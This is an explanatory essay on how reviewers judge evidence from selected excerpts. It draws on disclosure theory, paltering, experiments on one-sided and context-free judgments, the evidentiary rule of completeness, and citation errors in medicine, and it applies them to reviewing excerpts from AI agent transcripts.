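Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may conceal but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy must be right on average, so some estimates can be too high only if others are too low. Since none are too low, no report can mislead the buyer about the product's expected quality.

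In the trial example, suppose the reviewer knows that the source has ten relevant sentences and that the vendor may show any number of them. A vendor with eight favourable sentences that showed only three would look as if it had only three, and the ratio would be 1 to 273 against it. If it showed all eight, the ratio would be 28 to 1 in its favour. The vendor therefore has an interest in showing every favourable sentence, and the reviewer can infer that the sentences it leaves out are not favourable.

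### Where the argument fails in review

People usually use excerpts because they can't take in everything, which breaks an assumption of Grossman's argument. He limits it to facts that take almost no effort to communicate and check, such as a diamond's weight. His counterexample is a doctor who could prove her skill at treating ulcers only by giving the patient about four years of medical training. A long technical transcript is more like the doctor's skill than the diamond's weight.

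Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a fixed number of observations. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. If sentences are either favourable or unfavourable, this is the same as the vendor showing three favourable sentences whenever it can. The ratio is then 1.2, so even a perfectly sceptical reviewer learns little. She would learn more if sentences varied in how favourable they were, because a source whose three best sentences are only mildly favourable is probably a poor one.

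Completeness is also hard to check. Grossman's seller can give a warranty, and Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". To check that statement against a transcript, someone who understands the question would have to search the whole transcript again.

The most serious failure comes when the reviewer doesn't know what the selector held. Suppose the vendor shows every favourable sentence, as unravelling predicts, but the trial may have produced either three relevant sentences or ten, with equal probability. Three favourable sentences out of three give a ratio of 8 for the agent, and three out of ten give 273 to 1 against it. A reviewer who can't tell which trial she is looking at gets:

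- If the agent is careful: (0.512 + 0.00079) ÷ 2 = 0.256
- If the agent is careless: (0.064 + 0.215) ÷ 2 = 0.139

The ratio is about 1.8. A vendor with seven damaging sentences to hide now looks exactly like one with nothing to hide, and gains a little from this. Silence has an innocent explanation, so the vendor is no longer under pressure to disclose. Milgrom suggested modelling the amount of data as a random number that the buyer can't verify, but did not pursue the idea. Wioletta Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* studies a related problem, in which an adviser who can't lie may be honest or may have an agenda. One of its examples is a patient who doesn't know which factors matter when choosing a treatment and depends on a doctor who may profit from one of the options. She doesn't know which facts to expect, so she can't be suspicious when one is missing.

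The selector may not know either. In the database case, the engineer saw no instruction to delete Tuesday's backup, but the monitoring program looked only for confessions and would never have passed on an instruction. The absence of one therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and the engineer would have been wrong to count it against the agent. If the program would have found and passed on such an instruction 90% of the time, its absence would have been 10-to-1 evidence that none existed.

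Unravelling also requires a selector that wants to be believed and changes its behaviour when readers grow suspicious. A vendor meets this condition, but a program with a fixed list of search terms will not disclose more in response to scepticism until someone rewrites it. The reader must also know which way the selection is biased, because "assume the worst" means opposite things for a vendor's highlights and a monitor's alerts. Finally, the reader must treat missing information as bad news, and whether readers do so is a question for experiments rather than theory.

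### Adding an advocate for the other side

An opponent can supply what an advocate hides. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise a 1986 result by Milgrom and John Roberts that the whole truth comes out if statements are verifiable and, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. The reader no longer has to work out what one party's silence means, because another party has a motive to disclose the missing information.

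Suppose the company's security team opposes the purchase and searches the same transcript for three unfavourable sentences to quote. If both the vendor and the team find three, the transcript contains between three and seven favourable sentences. The probability of this is 0.322 for a careful agent and 0.820 for a careless one, so the evidence favours carelessness by about 2.5 to 1. If the vendor finds three and the team can't, there are at least eight favourable sentences, and the evidence favours carefulness by 55 to 1. The vendor's quotations alone favoured carefulness by only 1.2 to 1, so most of the new information comes from whether a motivated opponent could find enough unfavourable sentences to quote in response.

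This works only if the opponent has access to the same source. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies, where each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that will more likely than not work well for them. Each company can reveal how well its own drug works, or say nothing:

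- If neither reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients.
- If only one does, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%.
- If both do, each sells to 34%.

When two rival drug companies can each disclose only how well their own drug works, each sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does. Patients therefore learn nothing, although both companies would do better if both disclosed. If each company could also reveal how well the other's drug works, each would gain by exposing its rival, and full disclosure would be a stable outcome. Two AI vendors who can each quote only from their own trials are in much the same position as the drug companies.

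The model also assumes that no party can drown out another with useless messages, because the receiver processes everything without effort. Reviewers can't do that, so an advocate with weaker material may still win by submitting more of it. Yudkowsky writes that courts rely on the idea that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased one. He thinks two biased advocates work almost as well as a single curious inquirer when a question has two possible answers, but many real questions have more. Researchers have also tested competing advocates with AI models, where skill at arguing may matter too.

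### Misleading on purpose with true statements

Someone who selects true statements in order to create a false belief is paltering. According to Schauer and Zeckhauser's *Paltering* (2009), a lie has three parts: the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener ends up with a false belief. A palter has the same intention and result, but the words are not literally false. Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, uses himself as an example. He could mislead by saying that he and his partner reached the finals of a recent world championship, without adding that a sizable fraction of pairs do or that his results are usually worse.

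Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that paltering may do more total harm than lying. A single contrary fact can expose a liar, while a palterer can point to the exact words and say that the listener misunderstood. There may also be only one or two ways to lie about something but many ways to palter about it. They offer the claim about total harm as a conjecture, since nobody has measured it, but their point about detection clearly applies to verified quotes.

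Paltering also differs from lying by omission. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes a company whose sales have grown for ten years but will probably be flat next year. A negotiator who is asked about next year and predicts growth is lying. One who doesn't correct the other side's mistaken assumption of growth is lying by omission. One who replies that sales have grown consistently for ten years is paltering, because that true statement actively leads the other side to expect growth. A vendor who presents three favourable sentences while holding seven unfavourable ones would mislead in the same way.

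People seem more comfortable misleading others with true statements than lying. In one experiment, 550 online participants played the seller of a used car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the problems or flatly deny them, while others could either admit them or evade the question by truthfully saying how smoothly the car drove and how well it had started in the cold. Of those offered the evasive reply, 71% chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie, even though the lie had an 80% chance of earning a sale and a one-dollar bonus, against 60% for the evasive reply.

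A monitoring program doesn't intend to deceive, so its selections are not palters under Schauer and Zeckhauser's definition, even if they mislead. But intention doesn't change the reviewer's likelihood ratio, which depends on which sentences the selector would have shown in each case. A hostile colleague who followed the same rule would produce the same ratio. A reviewer who knows the rule and corrects for it isn't deceived, even if the selector hoped to deceive her. Schauer and Zeckhauser mention readers who already adjust for the "representative" publications that people list on their résumés.

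The selector's intention matters more once the reviewer asks for more material. An honest selector who left out page 6 by mistake will look for it on request. A palterer will look for another true sentence that avoids the point, so the reviewer should ask a question that is hard to evade this way, such as how many relevant sentences the selector found and how many were unfavourable. Rogers and colleagues cite a 1999 simulation by Maurice Schweitzer and Rachel Croson about the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never mentioned the fault unless buyers asked about it directly. When buyers did ask, sellers were far more likely to admit it, though some lied. A direct question can't guarantee an honest count, but it makes the selector choose between giving one, refusing, and telling a lie that someone with the source could expose.

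## How people judge from partial evidence

Unravelling works only if readers treat missing information as bad news, and many people don't. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied how people form beliefs when a source passes on only some of what it knows. A substantial share of participants relied only on the information they saw. In an earlier draft, Enke (2017) reported that some people corrected fully for the selection, while many stated exactly the beliefs they would have held had they ignored it. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found that participants strongly neglected selection in a game where investors could learn from other people's results.

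### Readers who knew they had one side

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people allow for the missing half of an argument when they know it is missing. They wrote six short disputes adapted from real cases: two civil, two criminal and two about child custody. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest. The store had let him talk to employees on the shop floor for three years. Then a manager told him to use a back room, as the union contract allowed, and called the police when he refused.

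The first experiment used 137 students. Some acted as jurors and voted on every dispute after reading a neutral background and both sides' arguments. The others judged two disputes from the background alone, two from the background and the plaintiff's arguments, and two from the background and the defendant's. For each dispute, they predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. They also gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number, so a narrower range meant more confidence. The jurors made the same kinds of predictions about their fellow jurors.

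The instructions said repeatedly that the jurors had seen both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, so students could have guessed most of what the other side would say. They still leaned towards the side they had read:

| What the student read | Predicted votes for plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of 90% range | Average error, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
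| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

Readers who saw only one side gave narrower ranges than the jurors, by a small but statistically reliable margin. Their ranges should have been wider, because they had to guess at the missing arguments as well as the votes.

The results on accuracy are less clear. Readers who saw only the plaintiff's side were less accurate than the jurors, but readers who saw only the defendant's side were just as accurate. That was probably luck, because the jurors overestimated the plaintiff's votes by nearly two, and a lean towards the defendant cancelled that error.

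The lean was largest when both sides had strong arguments and smallest when the jurors nearly all agreed. Six disputes are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but if it holds, one-sided evidence misleads people most in close cases.

In another experiment, 203 students watched actors playing the lawyers in the two civil cases, with nearly four minutes of argument per side. The gap between the two groups' predictions was 4.9 votes, compared with 3.6 for the written versions of the same cases. Students who saw only one side again gave narrower ranges. They were slightly less accurate than those who saw both sides, but this difference could have been due to chance.

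Brenner and colleagues think that people are more confident when the evidence fits together, as it does when they hear one side's case rather than two opposing ones. They cite earlier work in which extra information about baseball teams made people less sure when it conflicted with what they already had, such as good pitching and poor hitting. If they are right, three flagged sentences that all support the same conclusion could make a reviewer more confident than a fuller, more mixed set would.

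Their last experiment tested a remedy by having half of 149 students rate whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read, before predicting the votes in the same two civil cases. This cut the gap between readers of the two sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they had mostly failed to consider the other side, rather than considered and dismissed it.

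This question would be easy to add to a review form. But the experiment measured how strongly people favored one side, not whether their predictions became more accurate. If the missing side is weak, making a reviewer imagine a strong one could do harm.

### Readers who did not know anything was missing

Reviewers aren't always told that they have seen only one side. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people an online article about a school whose local water supply was drying up, and asked them to recommend whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The rest read the neutral point and only one side's arguments, with 503 people getting those for merging and 506 getting those for staying separate.

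In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for it and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. All three groups rated the adequacy of their information similarly and felt equally competent to decide. People who had read only one side were more confident in their recommendation (71 on a 100-point scale, versus 65 for the control group).

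Half of the readers who had seen only some of the arguments then read the rest. The researchers expected first impressions to last, and about two-thirds of these readers did keep their original recommendation. But enough switched to bring overall support for merging back to about the control group's level. A minority could shift support this much because each group had started so far to one side. If 36% of the first group switched, almost all away from merging, support there would fall from 88% to about 52%. If 32% of the second group switched the other way, support would rise from 23% to about 55%. Average confidence fell from 71 to 67.

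This is more encouraging than McGlone's finding that the impression left by a misleading excerpt can persist even after people read the original. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that their readers changed their minds easily because they had no prior opinion about a fictitious school. An engineer reading an unfamiliar transcript is probably in a similar position, unless she already distrusts the agent.

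Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge the objection that participants naturally thought they had enough information, because nobody told them any was missing. The study is still useful because reviewers often aren't told either. It repeated an earlier experiment by the same team and found similar results, although the comparison of confidence was exploratory. Brenner's students were warned and still leaned toward the side they were shown, so a notice saying "these are excerpts" is unlikely to be enough.

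### Comments with and without the conversation

Both experiments removed a whole side of a dispute. Most excerpts leave out less than that, and often the omission makes no difference to people's judgments. Research on online abuse gives some idea of how often missing context changes a judgment, because researchers can ask people to label the same comment with and without the preceding conversation.

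In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two separate groups of crowd workers judge whether 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions were toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of the discussion. One group saw each comment alone, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Three people in each group judged each comment. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). The group that saw the added context labeled nine of these toxic, and the group that didn't labeled the other four toxic.

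So context made no difference to about 95% of the labels. But the group with context found only 16 toxic comments, and the group without it missed nine of them. Of the 11 comments that the group without context flagged, the group with context considered four harmless. These are small numbers, but whenever reviewers are looking for something rare, they can agree with better-informed reviewers on nearly every item and still miss most of what they are looking for.

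Later, larger studies found that context mostly had the opposite effect, making comments seem less toxic. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, had people label 10,000 comments from news sites with the previous comment visible, and compared the results with older labels from people who had not seen it. The yes-or-no toxicity label changed for 5.3% of comments. With context, the share of annotators who considered a comment toxic fell for 24% of comments and rose for 10%. "Keep the hell out", for example, sounds hostile until the reader learns that someone had just asked for the title of a film.

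Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had the same pool of workers label 8,018 tweets with and without the preceding tweets, about three months apart. The share labelled abusive was 18% without context and 10% with it. When context was shown, the share was 12% for tweets with one earlier tweet and 6% for those with more than five. Menini and colleagues attribute this difference to conversation length, but their counts suggest that the tweets themselves differed. Without context, the shares were already 20% and 14%, so context lowered both by about eight percentage points.

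Whether context makes a post seem more or less toxic probably depends on the material. Context often excuses a tweet, because friends swear at each other on Twitter, but it may make a polite Wikipedia comment seem worse by showing that it is sarcastic. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that the effect also varied with the group a post was about. Adding the surrounding conversation changed some posts about Muslims, Black people and women from seemingly benign to toxic, while posts about other groups tended to change from toxic to benign.

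When a label changes, the new one isn't always more accurate. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) re-examined the 1,070 tweets whose majority label had changed in Menini's data. One of the three reread them all and judged that context was needed in 55% of cases, the first label was wrong regardless of context in 21%, context may have misled the annotators in 10%, and the tweet was unclear with or without context in 14%. On these figures, context was needed for about 7% of all the tweets, roughly half the share whose labels changed. The figures rest on one person's judgment, but the same caution applies to the other studies. Raters also disagree when they see the same text. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that a single rater still flagged 6% of news comments that didn't contain the word "you" and that most raters considered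 harmless.

### Telling which excerpts need more

If context matters for only a small share of excerpts, a reviewer needs a way to find those excerpts. Her feeling that she has seen enough is a poor guide, since Gehlbach's half-informed readers felt as well informed as everyone else. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a survey in which more than half of crowd workers wanted more context for confusing tasks, but a misleading excerpt may not seem confusing.

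The excerpt's wording is more helpful for deciding which verdicts to check against the source. In Menini's data, the correlation between swear words and abusive labels was 0.77 when people saw tweets alone and 0.39 when they saw the conversation. A verdict that rests mainly on an alarming word is therefore worth checking, as is one that depends on an unexplained "that" or "both of these".

Xenos and colleagues trained a program to predict, from a comment alone, how much its toxicity rating would shift if people saw the previous comment. They had people label the 250 comments it ranked highest, along with 250 random ones. By a looser standard than a changed yes-or-no label, 39.6% of the top-ranked comments were sensitive to context, compared with 17.2% of the random ones. Giving such a program the previous comment as well did not improve its predictions in early tests, perhaps because the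 need for context is already clear from a reply such as "NO!!" The program would make a useful first filter, but a low ranking would not establish that a comment can be judged alone, since sentences that seem complete can still mislead. For example, someone who reads only "Tuesday's backup is gone now" cannot tell that the deletion was ordered.

A simpler policy is to open the source for every excerpt that a reviewer flags. In the Wikipedia study, a reviewer following this policy would have checked 11 comments and cleared the four false alarms. But she would have missed all nine toxic comments that had seemed harmless. To find those, she would also need to check the sources of some unflagged excerpts, preferably a random sample so that she can estimate how many others she is missing.

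The extra context can be short if it is well chosen. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowd workers rate replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations. Without the earlier conversation, workers rated more replies as relevant, apparently because they had no grounds to object. Agreement between workers about relevance, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.53 with no context to 0.70 with the whole preceding conversation. It was 0.75 when workers saw only the user's first request for a film and the current exchange. For usefulness, the whole conversation lowered agreement from 0.64 to 0.56, while the first request raised it to 0.71. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they couldn't check whether higher agreement meant greater accuracy. Still, the results suggest including the user's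 original instructions with any excerpt from an agent's transcript. In the database case, the administrator's message would have shown that the agent wasn't destroying data on its own initiative.

People may not read longer context. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers tended to ignore the conversation when it included more preceding comments. They got workers to read the previous comment by asking whether it was more, less or equally toxic. Brenner's remedy similarly made people answer a question about something they would otherwise have neglected.

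### Do professionals do better?

Most of these participants were students or crowd workers, and trained reviewers might be more careful. The best evidence on professionals comes from translation. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience to compare human and machine translations of Chinese news. When the translators judged accuracy from single sentences, they preferred the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation 52% of the time and the machine one 37%.

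Some errors could not be detected from a single sentence. In one six-sentence article, the translation system gave the same app three different names, including "Twitter Move Car" and "WeChat Move". Even an experienced translator who saw only one of those sentences could not have noticed the inconsistency. The system is now many years out of date, but reviewers still face the same problem.

Expertise seemed to help raters judge the text they were shown. In Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, two professional translators found a larger difference between the human translation and the best machine translation than three language-technology researchers did. All five could also see the neighbouring sentences of the Chinese original. With so few raters, the comparison is only suggestive.

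Lawyers have more practice than most people at anticipating an opponent's case. ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* describes a study that asked 481 American lawyers with cases heading for trial to name a minimum goal and say how confident they were of reaching it. The study found that the lawyers were overconfident overall, and 44% fell short of their goals. But lawyers also want their side to win, so the overconfidence may have had little to do with missing evidence.

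None of these experiments tested trained reviewers who judged flagged passages from a long record and could open the source or answer "cannot tell". Brenner's students could not ask for more information, and they were predicting votes rather than finding out what had happened. Reviewers who can check the source or withhold a verdict might do considerably better if they use those options. A company could test its own reviewers by giving one group only a sample of excerpts and another group the same excerpts with the full transcript. A third group, also given only the excerpts, would show how often verdicts differ between groups when the context is the same.

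## How courts and scientific literature handle partial quotation

The people in these experiments had nobody to tell them what an excerpt left out. In a trial, when one side quotes part of a statement in a misleading way, the opposing lawyer can insist that the jury hear the rest. Scientists also support their arguments with excerpts from other people's texts, but their readers seldom have anyone to point out what is missing.

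### A confession with its second half missing

In *Evidentiary Irony and the Incomplete Rule of Completeness*, the law professors Capra and Richter (2020) describe a murder trial in which a police officer testifies that the defendant confessed to buying the gun used in the killing. The officer leaves out that, in the same confession, the defendant said he had sold the gun months before the murder. Everything the officer tells the jurors is true, but they will naturally and wrongly conclude that the defendant admitted owning the gun at the time of the murder.

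Lawyers call the remedy for misleading partial quotation the rule of completeness, and courts have applied some version of it since at least the seventeenth century. Capra and Richter describe a 1960 California road accident case in which a police officer testified that the defendant had admitted entering a junction on a red light at about 30 miles per hour. The defendant had also told the officer that his brakes had failed, and the appeal court held that fair play required the jury to hear that too.

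American federal courts now apply Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which dates from 1975. When one party introduces all or part of a statement, the opposing party may insist that the jury also hear the rest of it, or a separate statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". In the murder trial, the defence could demand that the jury hear about the sale as soon as the officer had described the purchase. The added material can come from a different document or conversation, so a rule like this could in principle cover page 6 of the database transcript as well as the sentence after the excerpt.

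The right to interrupt is unusual because each side in an American trial normally presents its evidence in turn, and a lawyer who wants to add something must wait to cross-examine the witness or present her own case. The drafters of Rule 106 made an exception because they doubted that a later correction would repair the damage. McGlone's finding that a false impression can outlast a reading of the original suggests they were right to worry. In practice, judges have some discretion to delay the correction.

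The judge decides what fairness requires. According to Capra and Richter, federal courts have consistently read this test narrowly, requiring that the quoted part distort what the person said and that the missing part be necessary to correct the distortion.

### What the 2023 amendment changed

For almost fifty years, a defendant in the murder example could meet the fairness test and still lose, because the prosecutor had two possible objections that some courts accepted.

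One was hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but prosecutors can use a defendant's own words against him. The defendant can't use the same exemption to introduce his own words in his favour. A prosecutor could therefore present the part of a defendant's statement about buying the gun, then object that the part about selling it was hearsay. Some federal courts upheld this objection. Others held that a party who misleads the jury with part of a statement forfeits the right to keep out the part that would correct it.

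The other objection was that the defendant's statement was neither written nor recorded. The old version of the rule covered only "a writing or recorded statement" (Goins, 2023, *FRE 106*). Most courts admitted unrecorded statements anyway, under either the older common law or the judge's general power to manage the presentation of evidence. But a lawyer had to know about these alternatives and argue for one during the trial.

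The federal advisory committee on evidence spent about five years on the problem of partial quotation after Judge Paul Grimm raised it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) sent the resulting amendment to Congress in April, and it took effect on 1 December. Rule 106 now covers all statements, including those made through sign language or conduct, and lets the opposing party complete a partly quoted statement "over a hearsay objection".

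The committee's explanatory note, reprinted by Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023) in *Evidence*, also explains how the jury may use the added words. Sometimes they only supply context. If the question is why someone acted, the jury may need to know everything that person had heard beforehand, whether or not it was true. In the murder example, however, the remark about selling the gun corrects the false impression only if the sale happened, so the jury may treat the remark as evidence that it did. This helps the defendant, who gets his own account before the jury without testifying.

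The defendant still has to prove that he made the omitted remark. If the officer denies hearing it and nobody recorded the conversation, the defence needs other admissible evidence to show that the officer's version was misleading. The judge can also exclude the remark if the difficulty of proving it substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The protection is therefore weakest for unrecorded conversations, where a selective account is also hardest to expose.

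Capra had an interest in the outcome because he was the committee's reporter, the academic who helps it with drafting, when he and Richter published their case for the change. But few people opposed the change. The committee supported it unanimously and received only a few public comments on Rule 106, compared with more than 500 on another amendment in the same package. Team Evidence's *2023 Amendment*, a supplement to a law-school casebook, suggests the change may not have been strictly necessary but at least ended the confusion.

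Some states have moved their own evidence rules in the same direction. Alabama amended its rule, an Alaska appeals court reinterpreted that state's rule, and Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* page invited comments until March 2024 on a proposal to copy the federal text. The Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) included the federal committee's account of the old disagreement in a December agenda packet on evidence.

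### How much of the rest the jury hears

Under Rule 106, a court admits omitted material only if it corrects a misleading excerpt. The committee stressed that the amendment does not give "a green light" to everything that a party left out. Its example is *United States v. Williams*, a 2019 case in which a defendant first denied that a gun was his and later admitted it. The appeals court held that the prosecution could present the admission without the denial. The denial contradicted the admission and might have interested the jury, but leaving it out did not change what the admission meant.

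This limit matters to anyone who wants to borrow the rule, because Rule 106 deals well with excerpts that misstate what the speaker said but does much less about accurate excerpts that leave out other relevant information. The jurors in *Williams* understood the admission correctly, but they might have given it less weight if they had known that the defendant had changed his story. The law mostly leaves the defence to fill such gaps with its own evidence, and the hearsay rule restricts what a defendant can offer.

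Correcting a statement is often hard to distinguish from adding to it. *Two Rules of Completeness* (Bouck, 2025) discusses a murder case in which prosecutors played parts of a videotaped interrogation to show that the suspect's expressions were unnatural and remorseless. The defence wanted to add parts in which he cried. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court agreed that these parts weren't necessary to explain the ones the jury had seen. That seems doubtful, since the prosecution was using the clips to show that the man felt nothing. The judge had offered to play the entire video, but the defence declined because it contained other damaging statements.

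Bouck argues that state courts should adopt a broader standard, which some nineteenth-century courts used and which survives in Georgia and in American military courts. In Georgia, when one party introduces an admission, the other is entitled to the whole admission and all the conversation connected with it. Under a broad rule, the judge doesn't have to decide whether each sentence is strictly necessary, but someone must still decide where a conversation ends. Georgia's supreme court has held that two phone calls from prison were separate conversations, partly because they covered different topics. A military court accepted a written statement composed directly after an oral one, while another rejected a statement made nine days later.

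Bouck also thinks the federal rule already allows the broader approach, because its wording refers only to fairness. In the 1970s the Justice Department complained that this was vague and proposed limiting completion to the same document and subject, but the rule's makers refused. The narrow limit appears in the committee's note, which does not bind judges. This is a reasonable point about the text, although decades of narrow decisions go against it.

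Bouck's other main argument relies on *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a crash that killed a Navy pilot. Her husband, also a flight instructor, had written a letter arguing that the aircraft had lost power. The manufacturer's lawyers questioned him about two remarks in the letter that seemed to point to pilot error, and the trial judge then stopped his own lawyer from asking about its main conclusion. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong. It reasoned that anything needed to prevent a distortion is automatically relevant, so it did not need to rely on Rule 106. Bouck infers that Rule 106 must be broad, because a narrow version would be redundant. But relevant evidence can still be excluded as hearsay, and since 2023 even a narrow Rule 106 has overcome that objection.

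John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise shaped American evidence law, preferred the narrow standard because he feared that parties would use completion as a pretext to introduce otherwise inadmissible statements. A broad standard also carries a risk outside court, because a reviewer who must read everything that either side considers useful context will soon be reading the whole record again.

### Lawyers quoting the law

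Lawyers quote earlier court decisions as well as witnesses, and they are not always free to leave out unfavourable law. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most states base their rules of professional conduct, forbids a lawyer to knowingly withhold from a court legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that she knows to be "directly adverse" to her client's position, unless the other side has already disclosed it.

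These conditions narrow the duty, so a lawyer in Ohio need not volunteer an unhelpful decision from Texas, one she never found, or one that merely weakens her argument. The duty covers law, not facts. She must not offer evidence she knows is false, but she can usually leave her opponent to find damaging documents.

The exception is a hearing at which the other side isn't present, such as an application for an emergency order. There, Rule 3.3 requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts she knows, including those that hurt her client, because no opponent is there to supply what she leaves out.

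A smaller dispute is over how much lawyers may tidy up a quotation. Court opinions quote older opinions that quote still older ones, so a sentence can fill up with brackets, ellipses, nested quotation marks and citations. In 2017, the lawyer Jack Metzler proposed removing these and adding the tag "(cleaned up)" after the quotation. Writers use the tag to signal that they have only removed such marks and citations or made minor changes, such as altering a capital letter. Many judges adopted it, and Justice Clarence Thomas used it in a Supreme Court opinion in 2021.

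Supporters say the tag makes the sentence easier to follow. Critics reply that brackets and ellipses show where someone changed the text. Without them, a reader must open the source to find out whether the writer removed clutter or an important qualifier. In *Callahan v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, also in 2021, a federal appeals court warned that the tag has limited use at best, and none if it hides relevant information. The tag does little harm when an opponent will check the quotation anyway, but it is riskier in a text that nobody is likely to check.

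### Citations whose sources do not support them

Scientific authors rarely quote another paper's exact words. They make a claim in their own words and attach a reference, which implies that the cited paper supports the claim. When it doesn't, researchers call this a quotation error, even if no words were quoted. *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) distinguishes this from a citation error, which is a mistake in the reference itself, such as an incorrect or incomplete entry in the reference list. A program that matches quotations word for word would have nothing to check in most cases of quotation error.

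Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, collects examples of inaccurate citations. One paper cited an article as evidence that alcohol increases the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the article was about treatment and did not discuss causes. Another paper reported that its human subjects had less lead in their blood than the level usually associated with kidney failure. It cited a study of rats whose kidney problems persisted even after the lead in their blood fell to normal.

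Researchers class both of these as major errors, because the source does not support the claim at all or contradicts it. Minor errors leave the claim roughly intact. One paper, for example, referred to "42 patients" when its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another reported that vitamin A levels in the blood had no association with cancer, when the cited study had found this only for breast cancer. The label "minor" is generous for the second example, because omitting "breast" extends the result to all cancers.

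*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) provides the best overall estimate. It combines 46 studies in which raters compared about 32,000 quotations in medical publications with their sources. An estimated 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (margin of error 14.1% to 20.0%), and 8.0% contain major errors. The error rate showed no sign of rising or falling across quotations dated from 1984 to 2022.

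Ten years earlier, the same two researchers' *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had estimated that 25.4% of references had errors and 11.9% had major ones. The fall from 25% to 17% comes from a change in how they calculated the rate, not from an improvement in accuracy. The earlier estimate mostly divided errors by the number of references, while the later one divided them by the number of quotations. Authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average, so the second method gives a lower rate. If a paper cites 100 references 156 times in all and makes 25 errors, the error rate is 25% of references but only 16% of quotations. When the researchers recalculated their 2015 data the new way, they got 17.0%.

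| Study | What it covers | Percentages are of | All errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | 28 studies | mostly references | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull | 15 studies | quotations | 14.5% | about 9% |
| Baethge and Jergas | 46 studies | quotations | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Wakeling and colleagues | 2,648 authors | citations of their own work | 16.6% | 8.1% |

The new method may slightly understate the error rate. For 22 of the 46 studies, Baethge and Jergas knew only how many references the raters had checked, so they estimated the number of quotations from the average. These studies had an error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. If some raters had checked only one quotation per reference, the estimate would have included quotations that nobody examined. The researchers describe their approach as conservative, which seems right.

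Individual studies also vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere between 5% and 46%. Part of the variation comes from judgment, because raters agree less about minor errors than about major ones. Some studies also count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that the review took from another source. Mogull left such cases out, which is one reason his total is lower.

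A journal's prestige is a poor guide to the accuracy of its quotations. More frequently cited journals had slightly lower error rates, but citation frequency explained only 7.5% of the variation. The harm these errors do is also uncertain. Baethge and Jergas mention an earlier study by Baethge in which 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the citing paper's message and only 5% were negligible. But a claim with a wrong citation may still be true, since another source may support it.

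### Authors judging citations of their own work

In most of these studies, researchers checked papers by strangers. Wakeling and colleagues instead asked the cited authors. They collected citations from open-access journals, emailed the cited authors, and showed each one a paragraph that cited their work. In all, 2,648 authors responded.

Of these, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate, 71.1% agreed, and the rest were neutral. On a separate question, 62.4% said that their article fully supported the statement, 29.5% that it partly did, 6.5% that it was unrelated, and 1.6% that it contradicted the statement. The last two groups total 8.1%, very close to the rate of major errors in the medical studies. The match may be partly luck, because the two projects defined errors differently, but they reached similar results by very different methods.

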